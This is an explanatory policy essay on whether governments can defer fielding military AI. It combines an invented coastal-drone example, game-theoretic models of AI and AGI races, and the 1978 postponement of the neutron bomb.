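# Can governments delay fielding militarily useful AI?

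## What counts as delaying a military capability?

Governments do not field every weapon they can build. Fielding means giving a capability to operational forces, and it follows a long series of decisions about whether to continue. Sometimes a government considers holding a weapon back even though engineers have finished or nearly finished it and the armed forces want it. The government may doubt that the weapon works reliably or that its use would be lawful, or it may fear a rival's response or the anger of voters and allies. Governments now face this choice about military uses of artificial intelligence (AI), where software can move from a company's laboratory to a headquarters in weeks.

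### From research to use

A weapons programme goes through research, development, testing, production, fielding and use. The Congressional Research Service describes three gates in the United States process. Milestone A starts work on maturing the technology, Milestone B starts engineering and manufacturing development, and Milestone C starts production and deployment. A programme must meet legal and regulatory requirements to pass each gate, and according to Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* a single official makes the final decision. The stages overlap in practice. Developers test throughout development, and early production models undergo further testing under operational conditions before full-rate production is approved.

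What remains after a government halts a military AI project depends on the stage the project has reached. Suppose an invented system called Lapwing consists of small coastal-defence drones that, once a commander launches them, find and attack landing craft without further human approval. If the government halts Lapwing during research, it has some papers and a few specialists, but doesn't know whether the software can tell a landing craft from a ferry in heavy rain. Starting again would take years. A halt during development leaves drawings, code and perhaps a prototype, but the team soon moves to other jobs, taking with them the knowledge of why they designed it as they did. If the halt comes during testing, Lapwing exists and a frightened government could rush it to the coast, but nobody would know how often it attacks ferries by mistake.

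If the government stops before production, it has a proven design but no stock, so fielding Lapwing would take roughly as long as a factory needs to build it. If it stops after production, trucks could deliver the stored weapons within days, but to crews who have never trained with them. If the coastal brigades already hold Lapwing and the government only forbids them to switch on the autonomous mode, it has fielded the weapon and restricted its use, and one order can reverse that restriction. A later halt is easier to undo, so it gives a neighbour less reason to feel reassured.

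With software, these stages are closer together. Copying Lapwing's targeting program costs almost nothing, so a government cannot rely on slow production to delay its use. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered that the newest commercial models reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. At that pace, a government that wants to delay has to do so through testing, security approval or the rules for use. Hegseth's memorandum lists testing and security approvals among the "blockers" to remove, and it sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

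### Deferral, moratorium, renunciation, cancellation

A deferral is a decision not to field a capability yet, while keeping the option to field it later. For example, in *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*, Carter (1978) put off production of the neutron bomb but kept open the option of adding its components to the warheads he was modernising.

A moratorium is a declared halt to a stated activity, such as testing or production, for a set time or until some condition is met. Simon Cleobury, an arms control specialist at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, writes in *Can Moratoria Break the Current Arms Control and Disarmament Deadlock* (RSIS, Singapore, 2024) that a moratorium binds a state politically but not legally, and that the state can revoke it at any time. Compliance is also hard to verify, because outsiders can detect a nuclear test but not necessarily secret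 preparations to resume testing. A moratorium on an activity need not restrict possession. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council, for example, declared a halt to nuclear tests and kept their arsenals. So a government may use a moratorium to defer a weapon, but a moratorium can also be unrelated to deferral, and a government can defer a weapon without announcing it.

Renunciation is a decision to give up a capability with no plan to return to it. Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and notes that states abandoned most of them. A government can also reverse a renunciation, but in a deferral someone has planned and paid for the return.

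When a government cancels a programme and its budget, observers learn little about whether it still wants the capability. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cancelled a ten-year initiative to build "machines that think". Maas recounts that it moved the money to more applied computing, so it had hardly renounced military computing.

The word "restraint" has several meanings in writing on AI. Maas uses it to mean withholding a technology indefinitely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use it to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten its adversaries' survival even if its AI would let it. The United States could make that decision and still field every capability it has. *The Closing Window* (2026) concerns limits on developing advanced AI, and recommends that governments track AI hardware and invest in monitoring chips so that they could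 impose a halt later if they judged one necessary. This is nearly the reverse of a deferral, because it preserves the option to stop rather than the option to go ahead.

### Three tests

Holding back a military capability counts as delaying it only if the capability is within reach, the government judges it valuable, and the government keeps the option to field it. All three conditions are harder to apply than they seem.

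A government delays a capability only if it could otherwise have fielded it. One that announced today that it was holding back large autonomous swarms might be giving up little. Jake Steckler reports in a Carnegie study of military AI that in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian maker of autonomous drones, called the state of swarming "overstated". People can also mistake real restraint for incapacity. Maas warns that unbuilt weapons end up as footnotes, and that people looking back tend to assume the technology never worked and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. Hindsight can also let officials pass off an engineering failure as prudence.

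The test of a capability's value is what the government thought of it at the time. Maas finds that states dropped technologies because of cost, because something else already did the job, because of bureaucratic infighting, and in a few cases because of genuine concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure. A state that shelves a weapon it thinks useless has made an easy choice, so a case reveals much about whether governments can wait only if officials believed in the weapon and held back anyway. Officials often disagree, and an air force may badly want a weapon that the finance ministry considers a waste.

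A government that defers a capability but wants to keep the option of fielding it must ensure that someone keeps paying for engineers, test ranges and suppliers. Otherwise, the deferral gradually becomes an unannounced renunciation. If the capability uses AI, the government must also keep updating and testing the unfielded system, because a model left unchanged for a year falls behind those in use.

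### Delays that are not deferrals

Most late weapons are late because of slow procurement. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reports that the average time for a major American programme to deliver a capability has risen to over 12 years. Even on a fast-track pathway meant to take five years, 18 of 40 programmes began with immature technology. No one chose these delays after weighing the merits of waiting, and they are not spent waiting for an event or new information. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight kinds, from culture to manufacturing, and most of them cause delays of this sort. It also describes a small deliberate delay. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship, not his government,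 chose to put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

Some delays are hard to classify because an official who dislikes a weapon may let a slow process run, and the records will look the same whether or not the delay was intended.

A supplier's refusal to sell can slow a government down, but it is not a decision by the government to wait. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to apply computer vision to intelligence and targeting. The government had not changed its mind, and it continued Maven without Google. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons falls into the same category.

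A government can also keep a technology from others while using it itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points to existing controls on exports of AI hardware and expects similar limits on software and algorithms. Such policies are a way of competing. They slow down a rival, and a state can impose them while fielding the same technology as fast as it can.

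### The AI capabilities in dispute

A contested AI capability is a military use of AI that some officials value but others question on grounds of safety, legality or stability. Five such capabilities matter most here.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Critics of the similar American definition object that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. It is also unclear how far the newest drones fit the definition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say Russia's Lancet drone finds and strikes targets independently, whereas Steckler maintains that every unmanned system in the Ukraine war still needs at least one human pilot.

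Decision-support systems for targeting, which propose or rank targets for a human to approve, are already in use. An American official said the Maven system raised the number of targets that staff could process in a day from under 100 to 1,000 with computer vision, and to 5,000 once it included Anthropic's model Claude. It is largely too late to defer this capability, but governments could still withdraw it or limit its use.

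AI in nuclear command would help gather warnings, pass messages or advise leaders in a crisis. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This still allows extensive use of AI in the steps before that decision.

Offensive cyber agents are programs that look for weaknesses in an opponent's networks and break in with little human direction. A state can build them without a factory and never has to display them in public, so an outsider would find it very hard to tell whether it had fielded them.

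Very capable general-purpose models are an unusual case because governments did not order them. Patell and Guest use the term "powerful AI" for systems that would outperform humans at most or all cognitive tasks, which several American companies say they are trying to build. A defence ministry can decline to adopt such a model, but that would not stop a company from building it.

### The security dilemma and the argument over speed

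International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for situations in which one state's defensive preparations make others less safe and lead them to arm. A government may buy Lapwing only to defend its beaches, but the neighbour across the strait sees drones that could sink its ships. Because the neighbour cannot be sure of the buyer's intentions, it buys drones of its own. The first government then takes this as proof that it was right to worry.

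AI seems to heighten states' fear of their rivals' military power. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that policymakers who do not know what AI weapons can do may overrate them, so as not to be caught under-investing. Patell and Guest consider an extreme case, in which a rival believes American AI will soon let the United States overpower it and attacks first to prevent this. They doubt that such dominance is technically possible, but the belief alone could prompt an attack. Rivals may be alarmed even by AI that no government decided to build. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a Go-playing program from a Google-owned company, as an extension of American state power.

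This gives a government a reason to wait, since fielding early may prompt a rival to build the weapons the government fears. That reason is weaker if the rival cannot tell that the government is waiting, and it may no longer apply if the rival has already decided to field them.

In his memorandum, Hegseth bluntly describes military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the fit between what a system does and what its users intend). A serious argument for speed is that forces learn by using things, so a state that waits forgoes the experience as well as the weapon. Steckler, who does not favor haste for its own sake, adds that doctrine, training and supply chains change so slowly that a military that starts adapting when a major war begins may be too late. He cites a finding that AI-assisted navigation raised the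 share of drones reaching their targets from roughly 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which means an army that delayed the software would have kept losing most of its drones on the way.

The opposing view is that unreliable systems are the greater danger, as much to the side that fields them as to anyone else. Simmons-Edler and colleagues stress brittleness, meaning that a model's performance drops sharply in conditions unlike its training data. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and commanders may go on trusting it because these models are partly opaque. Most of their examples are hypothetical, not recorded failures in combat. A firmer precedent is the rushed M-16 rifle, which was highly prone to failure when marines used it in Vietnam. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that Hegseth's plan measures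 success by the rate of adoption. That is a little unfair, since the memorandum also asks for measures of mission impact, though it sets none for reliability.

I would not expect one answer for all five capabilities, and neither camp needs one. -- 

The risk of fielding a system quickly depends largely on how soon its failures become visible and how much is lost before then. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if a new drone goes wrong, "we simply stop using it", which is a sound policy for a cheap machine that visibly misses. But a wrong entry in a list of thousands of proposed targets may look just like a right one, and a false warning in nuclear command may leave no time for a second try. Fast fielding therefore depends on people whose job is to notice failures, yet in May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 percent.

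The two sides also disagree about how much a lead is worth. Participants in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* expected American industry to field frontier AI rapidly and at scale, but questioned whether technological leadership alone brings military advantage. The war with Iran gives some support to that doubt. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, but Steckler judges that the speed did not bring strategic success.

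## When does waiting pay, and what does a rival change?

Lapwing, the invented coastal-defence drone, is nearly ready, and its government must either field it now or test it for another six months. Economists call the benefit of being able to decide later with better information "option value". The government should wait if that benefit is greater than what it loses by going without Lapwing in the meantime.

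### One government, no rival

Let p be the chance that Lapwing is sound and V its value if it is. Let L be the loss if the government fields it and it proves faulty, for example by sinking a ferry, and let c be the harm from going without it while tests establish whether it is sound. Fielding now is worth pV − (1 − p)L. If the government waits, it will field Lapwing only if it is sound, so it avoids L but bears c whatever the tests show. Waiting is therefore worth pV − c, which is better than fielding now whenever c is less than (1 − p)L.

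Suppose p = 0.8, V = 100, L = 150 and c = 10, all invented values. Fielding now is worth 80 − 30 = 50 and waiting is worth 80 − 10 = 70, so the government should wait. The same is true whenever c is below 30.

The value of a sound Lapwing, V, has dropped out of the comparison because the government gets it in either case. An air force that wants the system will probably argue that it is too valuable to hold back, but it needs to show either that six months without Lapwing would do serious harm, which may be true if an invasion is likely this year, or that the system is almost certainly sound. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting stops being the better choice once p, the probability that Lapwing is sound, rises above about 0.93. Two officials who agree on everything else could therefore disagree about the delay if one puts that probability at 90 percent and the other at 95.

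If p were only 0.5, fielding Lapwing at once would be worth minus 25, which is worse than scrapping it, but testing it first would still be worth 40. So a weapon that nobody should field today may still be worth keeping, which is the basic argument for deferring a doubtful weapon instead of cancelling it.

Tests are rarely this good. Suppose they would reveal a fault in Lapwing only half the time. Waiting is then worth 80 − 15 − 10 = 55, barely more than fielding now. If the tests also wrongly reject one sound system in ten, waiting is worth another 8 less, and the government should field at once. If Lapwing passes a test that catches half of all faults, the chance that it is faulty falls from 20 percent to about 11. A second round of equal quality would avoid an expected loss of about 8, but waiting for it would lose 10, so the government should field Lapwing despite the remaining doubt.

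L is smaller if the government can undo a mistake. If the crews noticed the first bad attack and switched off every Lapwing within the hour, the loss would be 40 instead of 150, and fielding now would be worth 72, slightly more than waiting. For failures like this one, it makes sense to do what the Ukrainian soldier does and stop using a bad drone.

The case for learning by use is stronger if some faults appear only against an enemy who jams and deceives. The government then loses c by waiting and learns little. But it can learn without equipping every brigade. Suppose it gives Lapwing to one brigade in ten and this reveals every fault. It risks a tenth of L and loses nine-tenths of c, so the trial is worth 80 − 3 − 9 = 68, compared with 55 for imperfect tests and 50 for fielding everywhere. This assumes that a fault in a tenth of the brigades does only a tenth of the damage, which is plausible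 for drones that might attack ferries but not for a false warning in nuclear command.

### A rival who may field first

If the government waits, the neighbour across the strait may field a similar weapon first. Let q be the chance of this, and suppose it would reduce the value of waiting by 100. Waiting is now worth 70 − 100q, while fielding at once is still worth 50, so waiting is better only if q is below 0.2. A planner who takes the neighbour at all seriously may well think the chance is higher.

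This calculation assumes that fielding early removes the danger completely, which favours fielding early. Suppose instead that the neighbour has a 50 percent chance of fielding a harmful weapon if the government waits and a 40 percent chance if it fields now. Waiting is then worth 20 and fielding now only 10, because fielding now reduces the risk by just ten percentage points. The claim that "they will build it anyway" is a reason to hurry only if hurrying would stop the neighbour or make its weapon less harmful. In a security dilemma, hurrying may even raise the risk.

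The government also has some control over how much harm coming second would do. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make itself more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win or slow the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In Lapwing's case, jammers that halved the harm from the neighbour's drones would raise the threshold for q from 0.2 to 0.4. If they cut the harm below 20, waiting would be the better choice even if the government were certain to come second.

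Each side's q depends on what the other does, though we have treated it as fixed so far. The neighbour is making the same calculation, and when either side hurries, the other raises its estimate of q. Economists call this a preemption game, in which players act early to stop a rival from acting first. Competition doesn't always destroy the value of waiting. In a model published in 2002, Helen Weeds found that two firms facing enough uncertainty about a technology may both delay investing, each content to wait while the other does. The result changes if the first mover takes nearly everything and everyone suffers from its mistakes.

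### When the rival shares the catastrophe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two states competing to deploy AGI. The state that deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I. With probability p the system is safe and worth V, of which the other state, the follower, gets a share S and the leader keeps the rest. With probability 1 − p it is unsafe, and both states suffer a ruinous loss D. So leading is worth (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I, and following is worth SpV − (1 − p)D.

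A state deploys as soon as leading is worth more than following. The term (1 − p)D appears in the payoffs for both, so it cancels out, and the state deploys once V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)p]. The size of the catastrophe, D, has no effect on this threshold. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

As an invented example, suppose p = 0.8, I = 10 and D = 150, and the follower gets nothing, so S = 0. A state will deploy if V exceeds 12.5, but the leader's expected payoff is positive only if V exceeds 50. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If V is 30, the leader's expected payoff is -16 and the follower's is -30, so each state prefers to lead, even though both would get zero if neither deployed. Doubling D to 300 leaves the lower threshold at 12.5 but raises the upper one to 87.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which states deploy at an expected loss.

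The problem gets worse if each state thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose a state puts its own chance of building a safe system at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7. It now believes that going first makes disaster less likely, and with D at 150, its threshold falls below zero. It would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from deploying one. For a similar reason, Tan doubts that a limited accident would slow the race. An accident might convince both states that D is large, but a large D would not deter them from deploying.

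Nuclear deterrence works differently in the model. If both sides can retaliate, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so its payoff from holding back is about zero. D then stays in the comparison, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. The size of a disaster therefore restrains a state only if the state would avoid the disaster by holding back.

Tan proposes two ways to close the suicide region. One is to make the leader liable for deploying an unsafe system. The leader would put money in escrow beforehand and lose it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. This penalty doesn't cancel out, because only the leader would face it. A liability of 2D, which covers the losses of both states, would make the leader wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two together, at a V of 87.5 in the first example. Tan admits that nobody could post twice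 the cost of global ruin, and treats the result as a guide to the direction of policy, useful mainly for accidents that people would survive.

The other remedy is to share the prize. A follower sure of a large enough S would have less reason to rush. The required share is (1 − p)D / [I + 2(1 − p)D], about 43 percent in the example, and it approaches half as the catastrophe grows.

Both remedies suit companies better than governments. Tan's players are sovereign states, and no regulator can hold a great power's deposit. A government might share the prize if it were profits from AI, but giving a rival 43 percent of a military advantage would defeat the purpose.

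A more basic difficulty is that Tan assumes the rival will deploy by default, so a state that waits merely lets its rival go first, with the same chance of disaster. Yet in Tan's model the risk of disaster falls with the time spent on safety research, so both states would face a smaller risk later if both waited. Tan leaves the question of how much joint waiting is worth to future research. The argument is convincing for a state that is sure its rival is about to deploy, but it leaves open whether the two could have held back together.

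Tan also says that autonomous weapons have the same structure, but I doubt that most of them do. If Lapwing sinks a ferry, its owner takes most of the blame and the neighbour loses little, so the loss doesn't cancel and the owner still has its ordinary reasons for care. Tan's reasoning applies better to dangers such as an accidental war, which would hurt both sides regardless of whose software started it.

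### When both sides could hold back

A RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), starts at an earlier point, when neither state has committed to a race. RAND is an American research organisation that often advises the government. In the paper's model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both bear an accident cost.

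The outcome depends on whether that accident cost is larger than (0.5 − x)(A − B), the gain a country expects from accelerating against a cautious rival. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, which are again invented values, the gain is 24. The table gives one country's expected payoff for an accident cost below 24 and for one above it.

| Accident cost | This country's choice | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
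|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Baseline | 60 | 21 |
| 15 | Accelerate | 69 | 45 |
| 40 | Baseline | 60 | −4 |
| 40 | Accelerate | 44 | 20 |

With an accident cost of 15, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does, so both accelerate and end up with 45 when they could have had 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. With an accident cost of 40, a country no longer gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. If both stay at the baseline, neither has a reason to accelerate alone. But if each expects the other to accelerate, both will, and that outcome is also stable. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

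If the rival accelerates, the country gains 24 by accelerating too, whether the accident cost is 15 or 40, because it bears that cost either way. This is Tan's cancellation effect again. Both models imply the same response to a rival who is already racing, but they differ on whether a state should assume that it faces one. Tan draws the same distinction when comparing them.

Public argument about AI often skips this question. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the usual reasoning, which is that we would like to stop, but if we don't build AGI, someone worse will. The post rejects the claim that this makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, prefer the term "trust dilemma" for a race between states. Some people inside the race talk as though they were in a coordination game. In January 2026 the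 heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too, though they gave up nothing by saying so. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a company would most want to press on when its competitors paused.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, in each of which AGI may or may not arrive. Countries earn something from ordinary AI progress in the meantime. Repeated rounds can sustain cooperation even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that accelerates today may lose the benefits of restraint in every later round. In the example with an accident cost of 15, the temptation to accelerate is worth 24 − 15 = 9. If each country has to choose one pace and keep to it, and AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, the baseline has to earn only 1 more per round than accelerating against a cautious rival. If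 the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 9 more. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when both sides think AGI is close.

All of this assumes that the two governments agree about the gains and the dangers. Suppose one puts the accident cost at 40 and the other at 15. The first will stay at the baseline if its rival does, but the second will accelerate regardless, so the first will too. Hegseth's claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment amounts to a low estimate of the accident cost. A Chinese planner who reads his memorandum has little reason to expect American caution, whatever the true cost.

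### Choosing a speed

Governments and companies can also change pace as they go. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two AI firms that can choose any speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum of one. They wrote it in September, soon after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. In the model, a safety threshold representing the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions advances at a constant speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm moves further beyond the threshold.

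Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always move at full speed. In pacing, a firm that is behind catches up, and the leader may slow down to let it. Once the firms are level at the threshold, they advance together at speed g. A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by departing from it alone.

The result depends on how dangerous racing is, measured by a single rate called the effective hazard. Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and b the smaller rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between these thresholds, either can be an equilibrium.

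The two boundaries correspond to what a firm loses by slowing down alone and what it loses by slowing down with its rival. A firm that slows from full speed to g gives up growth in its own profits at the rate (1 − g)a. If its rival slows as well, the firm gets back (1 − g)b, because the rival does it less damage. The firm therefore loses less when both slow down, so a moderate risk can justify slowing down together but not alone.

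In one of their examples, a is 2, b is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls in the middle range. A leader that slows down until a racing rival draws level, then races again, earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. That difference of only about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race. By the same formulas, two firms that start level at the threshold and pace together would earn 0.4 each. The firms would gain a good deal from restraint, but neither will slow down first without some assurance about the other.

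Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier to sustain because the firms give up less speed. With g at 0.9, the boundaries in the example fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Patience also helps, because a patient firm gives more weight to the dangers that build up later in a race. But Fudenberg and Koh do not claim that firms will show restraint from every starting position. If the leader is already far beyond the safety threshold, a pause leaves it exposed for a long time while safety catches up, so it may prefer to keep racing and enjoy its profits while they last.

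Secrecy makes restraint harder. Suppose rivals can't see a firm's internal progress until it deploys the result after some delay. A firm that cheats can then work at full speed and, by the time its rival reacts, have a lead of (1 − g) times the delay. If safety advances at half speed, a six-month delay gives the cheating firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, if the hazard never climbs too high, pacing holds only when the delay is below some limit. At high enough risk it holds whatever the delay, because even an undetected lead isn't worth the danger. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay, though governments are much less likely to admit inspectors to a weapons programme than companies are to admit evaluators.

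The players in Fudenberg and Koh's model are firms that care only about profit, and in a footnote they say only that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A disaster costs a firm in the model only its future profits, whereas a government would also have to count its dead citizens. Fudenberg and Koh note that taking such losses into account would make pacing easier to support. But a state that falls behind may fear conquest, not just lower earnings, which could make pacing harder to support.

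Military rivals also gain less than firms do from advancing together. Two companies with better products may both grow richer, which is why a is larger than b in the model, but when two armies both get better drones, the gains may cancel out. As b approaches a, the lower boundary falls towards zero while the upper one does not move, so the middle range covers nearly all risks below the upper boundary. If this extension is sound, military rivals could sustain mutual restraint at lower levels of danger than firms could, but they could equally well stay stuck in a race. The model does not determine which would happen, and the outcome would depend on what each side expected of the other.

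### What the disagreement rests on

These models reach different conclusions largely because their builders disagree about what the winner gets. Tan assumes that the first state with AGI will dominate the other in every field, so the follower's share is close to zero. Abraham and colleagues do not specify the gap between A and B, and acknowledge that coming second might even be an advantage if the follower can learn from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, deny that the winner would clearly gain a decisive strategic advantage, and conclude that racing has greater downsides and smaller benefits than its supporters believe.

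Even those who accept the winner-takes-all premise disagree about what follows from it. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would bring a decisive military advantage, and that states put their survival first. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous, partly because it would make war between the great powers more likely. A rival facing permanent defeat would have strong reason to fight before the leader finishes. Tan's model doesn't include this response, because the follower can only watch or deploy first. I find Katzke and Futerman more persuasive on this point, but their argument shows that cooperation would be desirable, not that either side would trust the other enough to try it.

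A winner-takes-all prize seems far-fetched for most of the military uses of AI now in dispute. An army that fields better targeting software a year before its enemy may win battles with it, and in a war that year could matter enormously. But its enemy can study the software's effects, copy the idea and deploy decoys. In the terms of the Lapwing example, the loss from coming second is large in some months, small in most, and rarely infinite. Officials who use the language of the AGI race to justify fielding a drone are also assuming that whoever fields it first takes everything.

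The models also differ on whether a pause lowers the risk. In Tan's model, a state that pauses alone changes nothing, because its rival deploys anyway. The same is true in Abraham and colleagues' model once the other country has accelerated. In Fudenberg and Koh's September paper, a leader's pause helps, but slowly, because any capability already above the safety threshold stays dangerous until safety catches up.

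Two months earlier, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) had assumed instead that the danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so once both firms have stopped they can safely enjoy what they have built. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and both know that they are rational, the race ends at a predictable point. If firms learn of each other's stops too slowly, in some equilibria both race until disaster strikes, since a firm that stops cannot count on its rival noticing in time. When each firm thinks it quite likely that the other will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm that can quickly confirm a rival's stop is tempted to let the rival stop first.

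The right assumption depends on the capability. Keeping Lapwing in a warehouse completely removes the danger that it will sink ferries. Targeting software already in use stays dangerous if the government merely stops improving it. Some of the feared dangers of very capable general-purpose models arise in the company's laboratory, and a ministry's refusal to field the models makes little difference to those.

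Models of this kind cannot predict what the United States or China will do, as those who built them mostly acknowledge, but they can show what a person must believe to recommend speed. Adding danger to a model doesn't settle the matter. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a series of games built for RAND, Root (2026) finds that cumulative risks to everyone could create the conditions for cooperation, whereas in Tan's model a larger shared catastrophe only widens the suicide region. Someone who expects the rival to deploy whatever happens will side with Tan, while someone who thinks the rival would hold back if it could be sure of not being cheated will see the problem as one of trust and detecting cheating.

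### Delay while others are fighting

Both the Lapwing arithmetic and the models leave out wars that are already under way. In 2024 there were 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state, the most in any year since the data series began in 1946. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang argue that researchers have paid too little attention to wars in which great powers do not fight each other directly, including civil wars and proxy wars. One of their concerns is that a force short of time and soldiers will deploy AI before it is safe.

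In the Lapwing example, fighting raises c. If the neighbour's landing craft are already at sea, the loss from six months without the drone may be 40 instead of 10, which is more than the expected loss of 30 from a faulty system. The government should then field Lapwing even if there is no race. Wars can also raise q. Kempkey and colleagues expect wars to speed up military competition by showing which AI capabilities work and spreading them to others, and they report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange such knowledge. A government that put the chance of being overtaken at 10 percent in peacetime might reasonably raise it to 20 percent after its rival's allies gain a year of combat experience.

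How far this pushes armies towards unsafe systems is uncertain. Kempkey and colleagues' point about hasty deployment is part of their hypothesis about losing control of advanced AI, which they call the most speculative of their three and do not quantify. The hypothesis also depends on smaller powers and armed groups getting hold of very capable systems. The pressure will be weak if safety measures reduce performance only slightly, or if commanders insist on weapons that behave predictably. Soldiers under fire have good reason to want reliable equipment, even if it arrives later.

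A war elsewhere may also make waiting less of a disadvantage for governments that are not fighting. They can watch which systems fail under jamming and buy the ones that keep working, without losing their own soldiers or ferries to learn this. That helps only if the combatants share what they learn and outsiders can see the failures.

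## How did the United States postpone the neutron bomb?

In April 1978 President Jimmy Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a nuclear warhead that NATO's commanders wanted and American engineers already knew how to build. He was waiting to see how the Soviet Union behaved and whether any European government would agree to host the weapon. A little over three years later, his successor, Ronald Reagan, ordered it into production.

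### A warhead for stopping tanks

The US Army planned to put the neutron bomb, officially called an enhanced radiation warhead, on short-range missiles and in artillery shells. Like every hydrogen weapon, it uses a small atomic explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light atoms, but it is designed to release more of its energy as radiation and less as blast and heat. *The Neutron Warhead* (1978), which Vardamis wrote as a serving American officer shortly before Carter's decision, quotes an estimate that an ordinary battlefield warhead releases about 5 percent of its energy as immediate radiation and a neutron warhead about 80 percent. Other estimates for the neutron warhead are about half as high.

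Armour protects a tank crew against blast and heat but hardly slows neutrons. A one-kiloton neutron warhead, with a fifteenth of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, would give unprotected people within half a mile about 8,000 rads of radiation, enough to disable them within minutes and kill them in a day or two. Vardamis thought that enough shielding to save the crew would make a tank too heavy to be useful.

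NATO's planners expected any Soviet invasion of Western Europe to involve three or four times as much armour as NATO had. They relied on short-range nuclear weapons to stop it, and most of those weapons would have exploded in West Germany. Vardamis cites a NATO war game in which the alliance used 355 nuclear weapons in three days, 268 of them on West German soil, and killed more than 1.5 million people there. Soviet generals might reasonably have doubted that NATO would do this to one of its own members. Senator Sam Nunn, the weapon's leading supporter in Congress, called this problem "self-deterrence" in *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*, a televised MacNeil/Lehrer Report discussion broadcast three days after Carter's announcement. He and others argued that the Soviets would take the threat more seriously if NATO could kill tank crews without flattening the nearest town.

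Critics agreed that the neutron warhead would be easier to use, and they objected to it for that reason. They argued that a president who believed he could fire a small, clean nuclear weapon might do so early in a war, and that the exchange could then grow until nobody could stop it. Supporters replied that only the president could authorize the warhead's use, and that any president would treat the first use of any nuclear weapon as a momentous step. Vardamis trusted Carter to see it that way but was less sure of later presidents.

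Both positions had a weakness. Supporters could not easily claim both that the warhead was usable enough to frighten the Soviets and that it was no more likely to be used. Critics feared escalation, but as Nunn pointed out, that was an argument against all battlefield nuclear weapons, and NATO already had thousands of them. If the alliance was going to keep them anyway, there was some case for a version that killed fewer civilians.

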